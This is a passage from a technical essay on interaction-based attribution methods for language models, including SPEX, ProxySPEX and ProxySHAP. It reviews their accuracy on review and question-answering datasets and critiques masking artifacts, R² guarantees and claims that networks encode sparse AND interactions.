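Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT on 160 film reviews. They also tested it with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic, and the features are words. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and the features are sentences. For both question datasets, v is based on the log-probability of the model's original answer, so separate effects that multiply the probability don't count as interactions.

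The accuracy measure is R², the share of the variance in the model's outputs that an explanation predicts on 10,000 new random masks. A negative R² means the explanation does worse than always predicting the average. The additive column uses Banzhaf values, and the pairs column uses Faith-Banzhaf at k = 2.

| Input | Runs (thousands) | SPEX | Additive | Pairs | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 16–22 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
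| Reviews, 32–63 words | 22–28 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 35–39 | 0.76 | 0.62 | not feasible | −6.77 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible | −17.31 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 39–43 | 0.55 | 0.48 | not feasible | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28–31 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible | −0.31 |

The first row is a weak test of SPEX. A text of 14 words has 16,384 masks, fewer than SPEX's budget for that length, so one could compute the whole game exactly. The longer texts are a better test, and on them SPEX clearly beats the additive fit but leaves between 24% and 45% of the variance unexplained.

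SHAP's poor results come partly from the test. Shapley values have to add up to the prediction for the full text, but the test uses random masks that keep about half the words. For a 1,000-word text, nearly all of these masks keep between 450 and 550 words.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, and asked the model whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a negative four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which they take as a sign that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, but they did not test it by rewording the question.

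They ran such a check on Llama 3.2 3B. SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in the last sentence, a remark about not having stretched. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, so the sentence did some harm, but the model still got about four out of five answers wrong without it.

### Trees in place of the language model

SPEX still needs tens of thousands of runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce this number by fitting a cheaper model to the masked outputs:

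1. Draw masks at random, keeping each word with a probability of one half, and run the language model on them.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from the mask.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in their experiments.
4. If it improves accuracy in cross-validation, refit these coefficients to the original outputs by regression.

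They used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks, or about 9,000 to 36,000 for a text of 500 words. The tests covered reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, an additive regression that sets most scores to 0. On the reviews and the captioned images, it matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. The saving in time was smaller, at three times for DistilBERT and five times for the image model. (The paper's main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the questions, but its appendix names the 3-billion model.)

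The method relies on hierarchy, because a tree finds a joint effect most easily if one of the features already matters by itself. To check for hierarchy, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples until R² exceeded 0.9 and listed the interactions with the largest coefficients. When they removed one word from a listed interaction, the smaller set was also on the list more than 80% of the time.

This doesn't mean that the words matter separately. Suppose the output is 1 only if three particular words are all present. Only the triple has a nonzero Möbius coefficient, but all eight subsets have Fourier coefficients of size 1/8. The hierarchy is perfect, although no word or pair has any effect without the rest. Parity, by contrast, has only one Fourier coefficient besides the constant, the one for the full set, so no first split helps a tree. Butler and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation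 with ten random five-word parities, where boosted trees did poorly.

ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which can differ from those of the language model. ProxySHAP, the method in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (May 2026), corrects for this difference. It calculates the trees' scores exactly, then applies SHAP-IQ's formula to the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions. By linearity, adding the two results gives an estimate for the language model. The paper reports lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ across 54 datasets, including text.

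The correction has the same variance problem as SHAP-IQ. On 32 tabular datasets, it improved pair scores when there were few features and many runs, but it could make higher-order scores worse. The paper recommends it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Otherwise, the number of runs should be far larger than n to the power k − 1, which for a text of 1,000 words is 1,000 for pairs and a million for triples. In practice, users can therefore only use the trees' own interactions for triples in long texts.

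### Removal tests and planted answers

We can test an explanation by having it predict new masked outputs or by removing the words it ranks highest. Kang and colleagues use the fitted function to find the words whose removal should change the output most, then remove them from the real input. On long inputs, SPEX chose more influential words than the additive methods. Butler and colleagues found the same for ProxySPEX, but with their smaller budgets, SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews.

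A large change shows that the words matter together, but it doesn't show which interaction among them is responsible. The test also usually measures the change in the same output that the method was fitted to. Butler and colleagues avoided this in an experiment on 96 attention heads of a Llama model. They used 120 history questions to choose which heads to remove, then measured the model's accuracy on 111 others. The models pruned with ProxySPEX answered more of the new questions correctly than those pruned with LASSO.

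Annotators of HotpotQA marked the sentences needed for each answer, so interaction values can be compared with human judgement. SPEX's top ten interactions contained more of these sentences than those of Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf at k = 3. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. These results are encouraging, but a model can use different sentences from the ones annotators marked, and a correct explanation of its answer would then score badly.

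Planted interactions avoid this problem because the right answer is known. Fumagalli and colleagues built games with 30 features by choosing 50 random sets and adding a random amount whenever every feature in a set was present. The exact scores follow from the formula. SHAP-IQ beat every alternative on these games, including the regression that had beaten it for Faith-Shap on film reviews. Such tests can reveal errors in an estimator, but they can't show whether a language model resembles the planted game.

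### A good fit does not determine the scores

After 43,008 model runs on a text of 1,000 words, a regression that scores every word and every pair of words has 43,008 equations and 500,500 unknowns. If any set of scores fits the outputs exactly, infinitely many others do too. The penalty in LASSO, the bins in SPEX or the splits in a tree determine which solution the user gets. Testing new masks can rule out some solutions, but only if the solutions predict different outputs for at least some of those masks.

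Suppose each word in a 20-word text adds 0.1 to a model's output, and having all 20 words present adds another 1. The output for the full text is 3, but an additive explanation that gives each word 0.1 predicts 2, which is a third too low. A random mask keeps all 20 words only about once in a million draws, so the explanation's true R² is still 0.99998. In a test with 10,000 masks, there is a 99% chance that no mask keeps all 20 words, in which case the measured R² is exactly 1.

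A high R² implies accurate Fourier coefficients, as Butler and colleagues note, because the squared errors of all the coefficients add up to the average squared error over all masks. In the example, the missing interaction changes the Banzhaf index of each pair by only 1/262,144, but it changes the pair's SII by 1/19 and makes the Möbius coefficient of the full set wrong by 1. Converting an accurate Fourier fit into another index can therefore produce inaccurate scores, especially if that index gives more weight to nearly complete texts.

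The guarantee is also weak when R² is moderate. SPEX's R² for the longest reviews was 0.71. At that level, a single coefficient could be wrong by up to 0.54 standard deviations of the output, and the Banzhaf index of a pair by up to four times as much. The errors are probably spread over many coefficients, but R² doesn't measure how they are distributed.

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* gives an error bound that covers the SII. If the substitute model's error is at most ε on every mask, the error in a score for k features is at most 2ᵏ·ε. For ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.2 for a pair and 0.4 for a triple. But using the bound requires knowing the worst error over all masks, which a random sample can't establish for a long text.

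### Masked text is not ordinary text

For text, both SPEX and ProxySPEX replace masked words with the token for an unknown word. Both papers specify this token in the appendix, but their main text describes a dedicated mask token. A typical mask replaces about 500 words in a 1,000-word review, and the result hardly resembles anything in the training data. The earlier objection to marginal filling therefore applies to practically every run here.

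Deleting words doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining text can be ungrammatical. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", measuring the interaction between "never" and "fails" requires running the model on three shorter sentences. "Her acting fails to impress" is normal English, but "Her acting never to impress" and "Her acting to impress" are not. Deletion can also join words that were far apart into a new phrase.

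The placeholder can itself create interactions. Suppose a model ignores the meaning of a 100-word text and outputs the square of the share of words that are readable. The output is 1 for the full text, 0.25 with half the words masked and 0 with all of them masked. Each word then has a Möbius coefficient of 0.0001 and each pair has one of 0.0002. The 4,950 pairs account for 99% of the full text's output, although no two words are related. An additive explanation that gives each word 0.01 has an R² of 0.995 on random masks. Neither this good fit nor the total of the pair scores shows that the masks caused the whole effect.

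Neither Kang and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues measured how much this matters in real language models, and neither repeated an analysis with a different placeholder or with deletion. A user could do so for a single text and keep only the interactions that appear each time. This would at least double the computation, and two unnatural ways of masking could still produce the same error.

### Do networks contain only a few AND interactions?

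Kang and colleagues base their sparsity assumption partly on work by Quanshi Zhang's group. The group claims that a trained network encodes a small number of AND interactions, each taking effect only when all its words are present. In other words, most Möbius coefficients are close to 0, and the few large ones are enough to reproduce the network's outputs on masked inputs. In 2024, Ren, Gao, Shen and Zhang offered a proof of this for networks that have no interactions of very high order, whose confidence rises on average as fewer words are masked, and whose confidence doesn't fall too steeply on masked inputs.

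Möbius coefficients can describe any v exactly, so the AND form alone is not a discovery about networks. The claim depends on few coefficients being nonzero, which in turn depends on the choice of building blocks. If any one of ten words is enough to produce the output, the description needs 1,023 AND coefficients of 1 or −1, but only one OR coefficient. The combined AND–OR version that Li and Zhang introduced in 2023 can be much shorter, but it is not unique. For example, an OR of two words can be written as one OR interaction, or as two single-word effects plus an AND interaction of −1.

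The third condition also concerns how a network behaves on masked text, so whether the network meets it can depend on the placeholder that replaces the masked words. In the model whose output depends on the share of readable words, all 4,950 pair coefficients are equal.

Kang and colleagues raise a practical objection to AND interactions. They report that an earlier algorithm, which relied on sparse Möbius coefficients, failed in practice because these coefficients amplify noise. The coefficient of a ten-word set is a signed sum of 1,024 outputs, so independent errors in those outputs make it 32 times as noisy as a single output. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so such errors shrink. The noise makes AND interactions hard to measure, but it doesn't show that networks lack them.

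SPEX's results partly support the sparsity claim. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, an average of 82 Fourier coefficients explained 71% of the variance, and for the longest DROP passages, 36 explained 55%. Kang and colleagues point out that these are a tiny fraction of all possible coefficients. But SPEX would return a short list for any model, because it searches 768 bins for one dominant coefficient at a time. The unexplained 29% and 45% of the variance could come from a few interactions it missed or from a very large number of small ones.
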